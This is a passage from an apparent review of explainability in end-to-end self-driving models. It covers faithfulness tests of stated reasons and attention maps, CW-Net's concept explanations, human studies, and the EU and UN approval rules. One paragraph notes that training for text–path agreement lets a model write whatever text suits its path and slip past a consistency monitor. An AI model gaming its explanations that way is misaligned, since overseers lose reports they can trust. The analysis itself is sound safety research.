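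This experiment can distinguish several faults. If the text still mentions the object after it disappears from the image, the text isn't based on the current image. If the text changes but the path stays the same, the object was probably not the reason for the path. If the path changes but the text doesn't, the model is responding to something that its explanation leaves out. The experiment can't show that the text caused the path, because a change in the image can affect each of them separately.

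### More favourable results, and a benchmark of causes

Other researchers found a stronger connection in one of the same models, Alpamayo-1.5. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports tests of ORION and two Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator, using a benchmark called VLADriveBench. The tests compared each model's stated intention to accelerate, slow down or hold speed with its action, and included interventions on the text. The paper concludes that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning affects its actions but ORION's does not. ORION's result is expected, because its planner doesn't receive the text.

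The two studies' results for Alpamayo-1.5 may not contradict each other. The text could have a real effect on the path, but a smaller one than the cameras have. The studies also used different scenes and measures. Manalu and colleagues report that Alpamayo-1.5 has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1 but was trained further with reinforcement learning, so comparing the two models could show whether such training strengthens the connection between text and path. For now, it seems reasonable to conclude that the text can influence the path in some models, and that engineers need to measure this influence in each model.

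*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether driving models can identify causes at all. It divides what is visible in a scene into three groups. If the car is passing through a green light, the light is "active", because the car would behave differently without it. A pedestrian waiting at the crossing is "dormant", because they have no effect now but could have one within half a second by stepping out. A parked car on the shoulder is a "distractor". This distinction shows a weakness of attention maps, which could reasonably be bright on both the light and the pedestrian although only the light affects what the car is doing.

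The benchmark has 7,285 questions, mostly yes-or-no, about scenes from nuScenes, and 1,000 reference paths for altered versions of the scenes. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models they were built from, so training a model to drive can make it worse at answering questions about causes.

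Models that answered more questions correctly didn't predict better paths for the altered scenes. A model told that a light had turned red, for example, might change its path far too much or keep driving as before. Chembu and colleagues conclude that neither a fluent reason nor an accurate path in the original scene is evidence of causal understanding. That seems right, but the lack of correlation is weaker evidence about any single model. The comparison covers at most 13 models, so it could easily miss a moderate correlation. Answers to benchmark questions also aren't the reasons a model gives while driving.

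### Mismatches as a warning

Even if stated reasons are unreliable as explanations, they could be a useful warning signal. *Drive the Thoughts* is about checking, while the car is driving, whether the text and the path agree. It cites an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed the sensor input of Alpamayo-R1 and found that the path deviated 5.3 times as much when the stated reason changed as when it stayed the same. This doesn't show that the reason controls the path, since a stronger disturbance could change both. Even without a causal link, if sudden changes in the text often coincide with an unstable path, the car could respond to them by slowing down or handing over control.

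Some developers also reward agreement between the text and the path during training. This may reduce confusing explanations, but it makes agreement less informative, because the model can earn the reward by writing whatever text suits the path it was going to take. A monitor that compares the text with the path would also miss faults where the two agree. For example, the car-only network could write "stopping for the red light" at every queue without triggering a warning.

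## What people learn from a car's explanations

Premise 3 of the safety argument is that people draw correct conclusions from a car's explanations. Even a faithful explanation won't prevent an accident if the safety driver, who sits behind the wheel of a test car ready to take over, misunderstands it. Experiments measure whether people like or trust the car, whether they can predict what it will do, and whether they notice when it is wrong. Papers often merge these three outcomes. Trust alone is not evidence of safety, because people can trust a car that drives badly.

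People don't always prefer the explanation that helps them most. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Koo and colleagues. Safety improved when the car told drivers both what it was doing and why, but the drivers preferred to hear only why.

A person can also predict the car's behaviour well overall but fail to foresee its mistakes. Suppose people watch 100 clips, and the car makes a mistake in 10 of them. Someone who always expects correct driving is right 90% of the time but foresees none of the mistakes. Another viewer, who foresees eight of the mistakes but raises 12 false alarms, is right only 86% of the time, yet would be the better safety driver. A study that reports only overall accuracy could therefore make the first viewer look better.

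### Concepts inside a planner

The most direct test of premise 3 comes from MIT and the self-driving company Motional. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, and put it in a real car. A mental model is a person's picture of how something works. The preprint appeared in November 2024. *Nature* published the work on 2 September 2026, according to Zewe's (2026) MIT News article, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

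CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing planner:

1. The planner's early layers turn data from cameras and laser sensors into an internal summary z of the surroundings.
2. CW-Net computes a set of concept values from z, written c = C(z). The concepts have names such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner, H, computes the path from the concepts, so the path is H(C(z)).
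4. A screen shows the driver which concepts are active.

MIT News reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions, so that adding the concepts wouldn't make the driving worse. Tomov, one of the researchers, who works for Motional, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

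The claim that the explanations are faithful is based on step 3. According to Tomov, the final stage acts only on the concepts, so a concept on the screen helps determine the path. By contrast, the car would drive the same way without many of the text generators and reason branches described earlier. Kenny and colleagues chose the concept names first and trained the network to match them, whereas Motzkus and Bernhard found their concepts with a sparse autoencoder.

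However, a concept can influence the path without meaning what its name suggests. If the concept values are graded numbers, the model could learn during training to encode other information in small differences between them. For example, the difference between 0.62 and 0.64 for "close to cyclist" might carry information about the road's curve to the final stage. The screen would still show a real cause of the path, but under a misleading name. Engineers could check for this by rounding the values to 0 or 1 and seeing how much the driving changes.

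The argument from step 3 wouldn't apply if a designer instead ran such a network alongside the planner. The path would then be H(z), and the concepts C(z) would appear on the screen as a commentary on the planner's internal state, without affecting the path.

### The traffic cone

Motional's test car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone on a private track. The safety driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers took it away. CW-Net's screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. Tomov describes this as the planner "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data.

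The two explanations lead drivers to different predictions. A driver who thinks the cone made the car stop will expect it to stop at other cones and to drive on once this one is gone. A driver who has seen the concept will expect the car to stop at the same place with or without a cone, which is what it did.

Removing the cone shows that the car would stop without it, but not that the cone had no effect, so it doesn't fully confirm that CW-Net was right. The cone and the imagined vehicle could each have been enough to stop the car, like the red light and the stopped car in the earlier example. Putting the cone somewhere else on the track would test whether it had an effect.

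The claim that a falsely detected vehicle caused the stop depends on CW-Net's position inside the planner, which also makes the claim easy to test directly. An engineer can set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero at the same spot and see whether the planned path continues. If it does, the concept was necessary for the stop. Saying that the planner "believed" there was a vehicle would still be an interpretation, because the experiment would show only that a value that usually accompanies stopped vehicles was high at that spot and caused the stop. This is enough for a safety driver, because the car will behave as it does behind a stopped vehicle.

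An attention map would probably have done less to correct the driver, because it can only mark places in the scene, while a concept can refer to something that isn't there. If the map had been bright around the cone, it would have seemed to confirm the mistake. If it had been bright on the empty road, the driver would have had to guess why.

A missing concept can also be informative. In one case, the car always stopped for a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net's concepts indicated that it wasn't. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system braked when the car came too close. After noticing this, the safety driver became more careful around the cyclist.

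The published accounts of the case differ slightly. MIT News reports that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car did detect the cyclist but the planner didn't base its decisions on this. These statements could both be true if "the car" means the whole vehicle and "the model" means only the planner. MIT News also attributes the whole discovery to CW-Net's explanations, whereas in Tomov's account the concepts gave the driver a good reason for suspicion and follow-up analyses identified the backup system as the cause of the braking.

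Concept-based explanations have limits that attention maps don't. CW-Net can show only the concepts on its list, so if the planner reacts to a shadow or a puddle, the screen may show the closest concept or nothing. A concept like "approaching stopped vehicle" also doesn't indicate which of several vehicles is involved. Showing a location with each concept would help.

### Did the explanations help other people?

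The track cases involve very few people and are examples of surprising behaviour where the explanation was useful. They show that CW-Net can correct a driver's mental model, but not how often it does. The researchers also ran larger online simulation studies using real driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do.

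These studies measure prediction rather than trust, which makes them more relevant to safety than most research on explanations. But according to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026), an important next step is to show that people gain this insight early enough to intervene reliably. A safety driver may have only a second or two to read the screen, understand it and reach for the brake.

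False alarms could also be a problem. MIT News reports that the large set of labelled scenes lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but even a fairly good detector can be wrong most of the times it reports a rare concept. Suppose a stopped vehicle is ahead in 1% of frames, and the detector finds 90% of these but also gives a false alarm in 5% of the other frames. In 10,000 frames, it would report a stopped vehicle correctly 90 times and wrongly 495 times, a precision of about 15%.

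How much a false alarm matters depends on where the concepts are computed. If the planner itself computes them, a false "approaching stopped vehicle" can make the car brake, so the driver needs to know about it. If a separate network computes them alongside the planner, the same false alarm might be an error only in the explanation, and the driver might take over from a car that was driving correctly. The screen would look the same in both cases. Frequent false alarms might also teach drivers to ignore the screen.

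### Wrong explanations for good driving

Kaufman and colleagues studied what happens when a car drives well but explains itself badly. They made short videos in the CARLA simulator of a self-driving car in situations such as a pedestrian crossing the road or a flat tyre. They wrote three explanations for each, which the car spoke aloud and showed on its dashboard. For a car braking for a pedestrian, the three were:

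- "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road", which is correct.
- "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road", which gives the right action and the wrong reason.
- "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road", which gets both wrong.

Each of the 232 participants watched nine situations with all three explanations. The driving in the three versions was identical. Kaufman and colleagues later dropped three of the 27 situations because the car's driving in them wasn't perfect after all.

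| Average rating | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the same driving lower when the explanation was wrong. That reaction may be reasonable, because a car that announces a merge while braking gives people some reason to think that something inside it isn't working. If the explanation comes from concepts inside the planner, a wrong one is evidence of a fault in the planner, but if a separate text generator wrote it, the driving may be fine. Passengers normally can't know which kind of system they have.

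The participants could see both the road and the explanation, and they saw the same situation three times, so the errors were easy to spot. A passenger on a real trip gets one explanation and may not be watching the road. Kaufman and colleagues measured only ratings and didn't ask people to predict what the car would do next. The car never drove badly in the videos they analysed, so they didn't test a good explanation for bad driving, which is the combination that matters most for safety. They also had no version without an explanation, so it's unclear from the results whether correct explanations raised confidence or wrong ones lowered it.

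A wrong reason reduced people's comfort and confidence less in situations they considered more dangerous, which is relevant to premise 4 about rare and dangerous situations. Perhaps their comfort was already so low in those situations that a wrong reason made little difference. A wrong reason reduced comfort more in situations people considered more difficult. Ratings of danger and difficulty were strongly correlated (0.69) across only 24 situations, so their effects are hard to separate, and both results need confirmation.

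The experience had little effect on participants' general trust in self-driving cars, but afterwards they agreed less that they understood why such cars make their decisions. This was an accurate conclusion, because they had just heard many false reasons.

### How much detail passengers want

Vague explanations can hide some of a car's perception errors. If the car mistakes a van for a bus, "stopping for a vehicle" is still true, while "stopping for a bus" reveals the mistake. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested how passengers react to vague and specific explanations. In a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset, 39 people heard spoken explanations during several drives. Some drives had vague explanations that hid perception errors, and others had specific ones with either few errors or many.

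Omeiza and colleagues found that passengers in a simulator felt more anxious and less safe when specific explanations revealed many errors than when they revealed few. Explanations that revealed many errors also gave passengers a stronger urge to take over than vague ones did, although the simulator didn't let them. The effect of vague explanations on perceived safety is less clear. The researchers report in their abstract that hiding the errors made people feel less safe, but in their introduction they describe the effect as not significant. Neither result matches their hypothesis that vague explanations would make people feel safer.

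Anxiety can be appropriate. A safety driver ought to worry if the car confuses pedestrians with signposts, though a passenger in the back seat gains nothing by worrying about harmless errors, like confusing a van with a bus. Omeiza and colleagues make a similar distinction, suggesting that information about errors could help operators decide when to take control and help developers improve the system. A company that chose explanations by how calm passengers felt would tend to remove this information.

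The explanations in this study came from a separate model, not a driving network. The model predicted the simulated car's actions and produced reasons for them. When a prediction was wrong, the software used fixed rules and the simulator's records instead. The researchers then edited the explanations. The study therefore examines how people react to explanations and provides no evidence about faithfulness.

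### Showing people heat maps

*Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) tested heat maps on people. The maps came from separate methods that estimate how much each pixel or object affects a driving model's output, not from attention weights. The models decided whether a car could accelerate, steer left or steer right in a given scene.

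Five people with driving licences rated the maps from 1 to 5. They also did a more objective task, in which the researchers revealed an image bit by bit, starting with the parts that the map marked as most important. The participants used what they could see to judge which actions were possible. A map scored well if these judgements matched the ones they made from the whole image.

This task shows whether a map covers what a person needs to drive, but not whether the person understands the model. Suppose a model wrongly decides that the car can steer left across a solid yellow line, and the map highlights the line. Participants would see the line, correctly judge that the car can't steer left, and give the map a high score, even though none of them had predicted the model's mistake.

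Zhang and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that seeking only to satisfy people can encourage manipulative explanations, so they also measured faithfulness by masking the marked areas and checking how much the model's output changed. Maps of whole objects did better than maps of pixels on both satisfaction and faithfulness. The advantage in faithfulness is partly due to the test's design, because the object method also computes importance by masking objects.

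Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the other studies above tested whether attention maps help people predict a driving model's failures. Such an experiment would need three groups. One would watch clips of the car with its attention maps, another would watch the clips alone, and a third would watch them with convincing maps from a different network. All three would then watch new clips that stop just before the car acts, and predict what it will do. In some of these clips, the car would have to be about to make a mistake. If the first group predicted more mistakes than the second without raising more false alarms, people would have learned something from the maps. If the third group did as well as the first, the benefit wouldn't have come from the network's own attention.

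### Corrected beliefs and undeserved trust

CW-Net's cone and cyclist cases support an optimistic reading of this research. Experienced people can misunderstand a car they watch every day, and a short explanation can replace a wrong belief with a more accurate one. In the cyclist case, the explanation rightly lowered the driver's trust. Kaufman and colleagues' participants also became less willing to rely on the car when its explanations were visibly wrong, so people don't accept every explanation they are given.

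Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones. If an empty explanation reassures people as much as a real one, their reassurance isn't evidence that they have learned anything. But Kaufman and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations did little to create trust when the system performed badly, and they describe the evidence on over-reliance as conflicting.

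The two readings are compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of error. People can notice when an explanation contradicts what they see, such as when it mentions a cyclist and they see a pedestrian. Kaufman and colleagues argue that driving is a good subject for this research because ordinary people can check explanations against their own knowledge of the road. But that knowledge doesn't help when an explanation fits the scene and gives the wrong cause for the car's decision. If the car-only network from the earlier examples announced "stopping for the red light" on a hundred trips, a passenger would have increasing reason to trust the car and no way to discover the mistake until the car was first in line at a red light.

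## Explanations as evidence that a car is safe

An authority that approves self-driving cars has to judge a system it didn't build, before crashes can show whether the system is safe. Manufacturers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, and a draft United Nations regulation emphasises this kind of structured argument, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An attention map or a stated reason can enter such an argument only as support for a particular claim. Its value depends on whether it is faithful and whether the assessor reads it correctly. It also depends on premise 4, that explanations that hold on ordinary roads still hold in the rare situations that decide safety.

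### What a piece of evidence has to do

A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe as a taxi in this city", and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. One narrow claim might be that the car yields to pedestrians, and a still narrower one that it does so in rain. The safety case also includes an argument that the narrow claims are together enough to support the broad one. An assessor can then object to a specific step, for example because no claim covers night driving.

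Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false:

strength = P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Suppose the claim is that a car brakes at crossings because of the pedestrians, and the alternative is that it brakes because of the painted stripes. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a network that relies on pedestrians produces a map that is bright on the pedestrian in 95% of scenes. A network that relies on the stripes does so in 80%, because the two are so close together. The strength of this evidence is the ratio of those rates, about 1.2, so an assessor who gave the claim a 50% chance should raise that to 54%. The evidence is stronger if the experimenter removes the pedestrian and the car drives on. If this happens with 95% of networks that rely on pedestrians and 10% of those that rely on the stripes,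 the strength is 9.5 and the assessor should move to about 90%.

The evidence also has to cover the same conditions as the claim and come from the software version in the car. Equally accurate networks can rely on different features, so an attention map from last year's version may not show what this year's version relies on.

### What the EU regulation requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for type approval of fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles on fixed routes and cars that park themselves. In type approval, an authority checks a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it.

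Many of the requirements concern behaviour. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. For road users who cut into the car's lane, the regulation sets a minimum time to collision, above which the car has to avoid hitting them. The published values follow from

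time = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β is the car's maximum braking (6 m/s²), ρ is the time it needs to start braking (0.1 s) and τ is the time it then needs to reach full braking (0.3 s). At 60 km/h this gives 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. A car can meet the requirement whatever its reason for braking.

Three other provisions come closer to explanations. The manufacturer of an automated driving system (ADS) must list every input and sensed variable, with "a description of how each variable affects the ADS behaviour". This works well for a modular system, where one variable might be the distance to the car ahead. In an end-to-end driving model, the inputs are millions of pixel values. Nobody could usefully describe the effect of each pixel, and an assessor would learn almost nothing from the true statement that the front camera affects steering and braking. The manufacturer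 could fill some of the gap with interventions that measure how the planned path changes when a camera or a kind of object is missing.

The manufacturer must also analyse how the car makes driving decisions, as part of a wider hazard analysis. The authority then makes spot checks to establish that the safety argument is understandable and logical, and that the manufacturer has implemented it. An explanation method could help here, but the text doesn't prescribe one.

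The last of the three provisions requires the car to log 17 kinds of occurrence, including collisions, failures and the start of emergency operation, and to store the time, the position and the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate" for each. It doesn't specify how the system should determine the reason. For a failed sensor, a fault code would be enough. For emergency braking by an end-to-end network, the reason might come from a text generator with little access to the network's computation, but it would look as official in the log as a fault code.

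The European Commission also requires a kind of intervention, in which the authority simulates a fault in any individual unit and checks how the car reacts. But a unit is whatever the assessment treats as a single entity. If a manufacturer presents its whole driving network as one unit, these checks show how the car reacts when the network fails, without showing what happens inside the network.

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) analyses the regulation as a response to opacity. Eriksson finds that its scenario tests evaluate the behaviour of the overall system, not the mechanisms of specific components. He also argues that the uncertainty is never resolved before approval, and that both the regulation and the technology are adjusted continually once the cars are on the road, with the public as subjects of an extended experiment. The documentation requirements partly address mechanisms,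 but a manufacturer can meet them with a description, whereas the car must pass a test to meet the driving requirements.

### A parking test that removes the cause

An amendment from March 2026 shows that a behavioural test can also provide evidence about causes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. The manufacturer has to state the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect and react to. In one of the tests, the tester does the following:

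1. Place an object of that size on the car's intended path and check that the car stops before it.
2. Remove the object and check that the car continues.

The tester repeats this in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The second step helps identify what caused the car to stop. A car that stopped because of a shadow at that spot would pass the first step but stay where it was after the object had gone, as Motional's car did when the researchers took away the traffic cone. The test needs no attention map or access to the network. It doesn't rule out that the car responds to any object in its path without distinguishing a child from a cardboard box, but this is probably harmless for parking.

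### The UN texts, the UK Act and the industry standards

The United Nations has two new texts on automated driving, each under a different treaty on vehicle rules. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty and takes effect in a country only after that country writes it into its own law (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty and deals with vehicle approvals. After the June 2026 vote, UN News (2026) reported that the new rules should enter into force in about a month, but that was too early for Regulation 185. According to a United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it can't be in force before the end of January 2027.

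In March, a representative of Japan explained the approach to other governments, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria. Cars must also have a system that stores safety-relevant data. The standard is a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers may choose how to apply it. Under a draft amendment to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they should explain their choice, and no single approach is presumed better.

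This allows explanations as evidence without requiring them for approval, so much depends on how strict each assessor is. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN group still has end-to-end systems and the safety-case provisions on its agenda for a December 2026 meeting in The Hague. It also reports that a separate UN group on AI plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, and that final drafts of amendments to both texts are due in January 2029. End-to-end systems will therefore reach the roads before the UN has detailed guidance on them.

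Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorisation depends on how a vehicle behaves. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously both safely and legally, and the Act ties its safety principles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents and makes it an offence to give false or misleading safety information. A company therefore has good reason not to present a generated explanation as the established cause of a decision.

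Three industry standards deal with the engineering behind such approvals. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a perception network failing to recognise a person in dark clothing. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures and try to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies safety engineering to AI components and requires an assurance argument covering areas such as training data, testing and monitoring after release. UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, centres on the safety case. It sets no pass mark for driving. Instead, the manufacturer argues that its evidence is sufficient, and an independent assessor reviews the safety case.

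| Rule or standard | Main requirement | Where an explanation could fit |
|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426 | Tested behaviour, documentation and records | Effects of inputs; recorded reasons |
| UN Regulation 185 (not in force) | Safety case, safety management and monitoring | Evidence in the safety case |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Safe and legal driving | Incident investigations |
| ISO 21448 | Analysis and testing of hazardous scenarios | Finding triggering conditions |
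| ISO/PAS 8800 | Assurance argument for AI components | Evidence in that argument |
| UL 4600 | Safety case with independent assessment | Evidence in the safety case |

### The case for explanations in assurance

Supporters of explanations argue that test results can hide faults. The car-only network, which stops for queues and ignores red lights, would pass every test in which another car was ahead of it. Sanchi (2026), in the journal *AI and Society*, and Kuznietsov and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, see a place for explanations in safety assurance because they can expose such faults and support scrutiny.

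Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed research on explainable driving systems and found five ways explainability could contribute to safety. Designers can make a component interpretable from the start, or approximate an opaque one with a simpler model. They can also attach explanations to a component's outputs, monitor it on the road, or use explanations to validate it before release. These uses need different degrees of faithfulness. A monitor needs only a signal that tends to change before a failure, whereas a validation argument may need the stated reason for a decision to be the actual one.

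Scrutiny matters most after an accident. Balcombe (2023), in slides for a UN telecommunications symposium, describes a girl called Molly who is crossing a road alone when an unoccupied self-driving car hits her. There are no witnesses, so the investigators depend on the car's software for evidence. Among other things, they need to know whether and when the car detected her, and when it started to brake. They can get this from a log made at the time, without any theory of how the network decides. Explaining why the car braked late is harder, and an attention map stored with the log would at best help them choose what to test when they reconstruct the scene in a simulator.

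Some companies already offer explanations as evidence for approval. Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* describes a product that translates traffic law into machine-readable rules and checks a car's actions against them. One of the companies claims that the product provides "deterministic evidence" of safe and compliant behaviour for European type approval, and the head of its partner claims that it shows exactly why a vehicle acts as it does. The first claim is plausible for rules that the company has encoded correctly, but the second is too strong if a neural network makes the decision. A rule checker can show that the car stopped where the law required, not why it stopped. The car-only network would pass that check at every red light with a queue.

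### The case against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects building an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. She argues that an explanation that agreed perfectly with the model would be equivalent to it, making the original model unnecessary, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, people can't tell when it is wrong, so they can't fully trust it or the model. She also shows heat maps for one photograph of a dog, produced for the answers "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", that look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses but not what it does with them, which is the objection to premise 2.

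She proposes instead using models that people can understand directly. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy, especially when the data consist of meaningful features, and argues that where many models are about equally accurate, some are likely to be interpretable. Driving from camera images is a hard case for her view because the input consists of pixels rather than meaningful features. Kim and Canny reported a large loss of control accuracy when an earlier system had to pass all its information through readable quantities, whereas Tomov reports a loss of under 1% from CW-Net's concepts. Even in CW-Net, the layers that compute the concepts from sensor data remain opaque.

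Other critics would judge the opaque model by its results. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make this argument about medicine in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They doubt that current methods can justify an individual decision to a doctor or patient, and they recommend thorough validation of the system's performance instead. The approval rules for cars also tend to favor validation over explanation. Judging a model by its results avoids the problem of whether explanations are faithful to the model, but it requires tests that cover the situations in which people get hurt.

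### Explanations as a tool for finding faults

Engineers can accept most of these criticisms and still use maps. Chen and colleagues saw their network attending to vehicles too far away to matter, which gave them a weakness worth checking whether or not the map was faithful in general. A misleading map wastes an hour of an engineer's time. But an engineer who finds nothing can't conclude that the network has no faults. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point around 1970 about testing, which can show that a program has bugs but can't show that it has none.

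That comparison weakens the position a little, since nobody concludes that software tests are worthless in a safety case. A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence if the search is good at finding things, and engineers can measure how good it is. They could train 50 networks with known faults, such as braking for bus shelters instead of crossings, and ask analysts to find the faults using the maps. Suppose the analysts find 40. If an assessor thought beforehand that a new network had a 20% chance of such a fault, and the analysts find nothing, the chance drops to

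0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

So the maps would reduce the assessor's doubt from 20% to about 5%, if false alarms are rare and the planted faults resemble real ones. Without such a detection rate, the assessor can't tell how much a clean set of maps should reduce that doubt. The rate would also have to come from people who didn't know which networks were faulty, because anyone who knows about the bus shelter will see it on the map.

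### Faithfulness in rare scenes

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can measure faithfulness well enough. Rudin considers an error rate of one in ten disqualifying, while Jacovi and Goldberg would ask what the explanation is for. There is also no settled way to measure faithfulness, and the result can depend on how the experimenter removes an object and which score they use. A safety case would need a more specific claim that an assessor could check, for example that at unsignalled crossings in rain, deleting the top-ranked road user changes the planned path in at least 95% of scenes.

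A good average can conceal a complete failure. If 1 scene in 100 is dangerous, a map that is faithful in every ordinary scene and in no dangerous one is still faithful 99% of the time. The dangerous scenes therefore need a test of their own, and the number required follows from simple probability. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, an engineer needs enough scenes without a failure to bring this chance down to 5%:

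n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

An explanation must be right in 299 scenes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1%. A simulator can generate 299 versions of a child stepping out from behind a van, so engineers can run enough tests for the dangers they already know about.

Few studies directly test explanation quality in such scenes. Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary driving with accidents, but they used human gaze, so they measured the explanations' plausibility. Elimelech and colleagues explain the causes of crashes, but their method needs a crash to start from, and they applied it only to a car on a simple track.

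There are reasons to expect a map's faithfulness to change in rare scenes. A network may handle ordinary traffic by following the car ahead and use other features only when the road is empty. A separate emergency system may take over the brakes, as it did with the cyclist on Motional's track, and then the planner's map does not explain the stop. Unfamiliar images can also push the network's internal values outside the ranges they took in training. Good results on ordinary roads are therefore weak support for premise 4, although none of this shows that maps fail in rare scenes.

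### Whether behavioural tests can cover rare situations

The same formula shows how hard it is to establish safety from behaviour alone. The European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative target for introducing automated vehicles. A fleet would have to drive for about 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. The EU's small-series scheme has allowed 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. That many vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years, and strictly speaking a significant software update would restart the count. Kalra and Paddock (2016) similarly calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet on American roads would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate with the same confidence that it is as safe as human drivers.

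Regulators know this, and the EU regulation combines road tests with simulation and chosen scenarios. Manufacturers must also generate critical scenarios beyond those listed, and should consider values that no database contains yet. Scenario tests are far more efficient than waiting for dangerous situations to occur on the road. But somebody has to think of each scenario first, and a simulator reproduces only the features its designers included. If a camera network relies on some detail of real skin or fabric, simulated pedestrians may not reveal it.

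A test result covers only the scenes in the test, and a safety case has to show that the car is also safe in others. One way is to argue that the new scenes are similar to the tested ones, but similarity depends on which features the network uses. Two streets that look alike to a person may be very different for a network that relies on kerb colour. Someone who knows that the car stops for pedestrians because of their shape and movement has better grounds for expecting it to stop for a pedestrian in an unusual coat than someone who knows only that it stopped 299 times. Whether or not attention maps reassure people, this is the best argument for including some evidence of how the network decides in a safety case.

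The argument requires that the account of the mechanism is true and that the same mechanism operates in the new scene, so it again depends on faithfulness and premise 4. Critics can reply that a doubtful account is worse than none because it encourages people to extrapolate too far, and they are right about unverified attention maps. But without any account of the mechanism, the remaining option is to monitor the cars on public roads and correct faults as they appear, which is the continuing experiment that Eriksson describes.

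### "The car yields to pedestrians because it detects them"

This sentence could easily appear in a manufacturer's documents. It contains three claims that need different evidence: the car yields to pedestrians, it detects them, and it yields because it detects them.

Suppose a car driven by an end-to-end model stops at a marked crossing where a woman is about to step off the kerb, and the attention map is bright around her. The map shows that the network gave that region a large weight, which gives engineers a reason to investigate whether she caused the stop. But the map doesn't even establish that the network detected her as a person. The bright region probably includes the end of the stripes and the dropped kerb, and the cells there also contain information from elsewhere in the image. The network may have learned to stop at crossings whenever anything stands at the edge. Engineers could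 still search a collection of such maps for pedestrians who received little weight, because those scenes are good candidates for tests.

Interventions address the word "because". An experimenter can recreate the scene in a simulator and vary the pedestrian and the crossing separately:

| Scene | Network that relies on pedestrians | Network that relies on crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at a crossing | stops | stops |
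| Pedestrian stepping out, no crossing | stops | drives on |
| Crossing, no pedestrian | drives on | stops |
| Neither | drives on | drives on |

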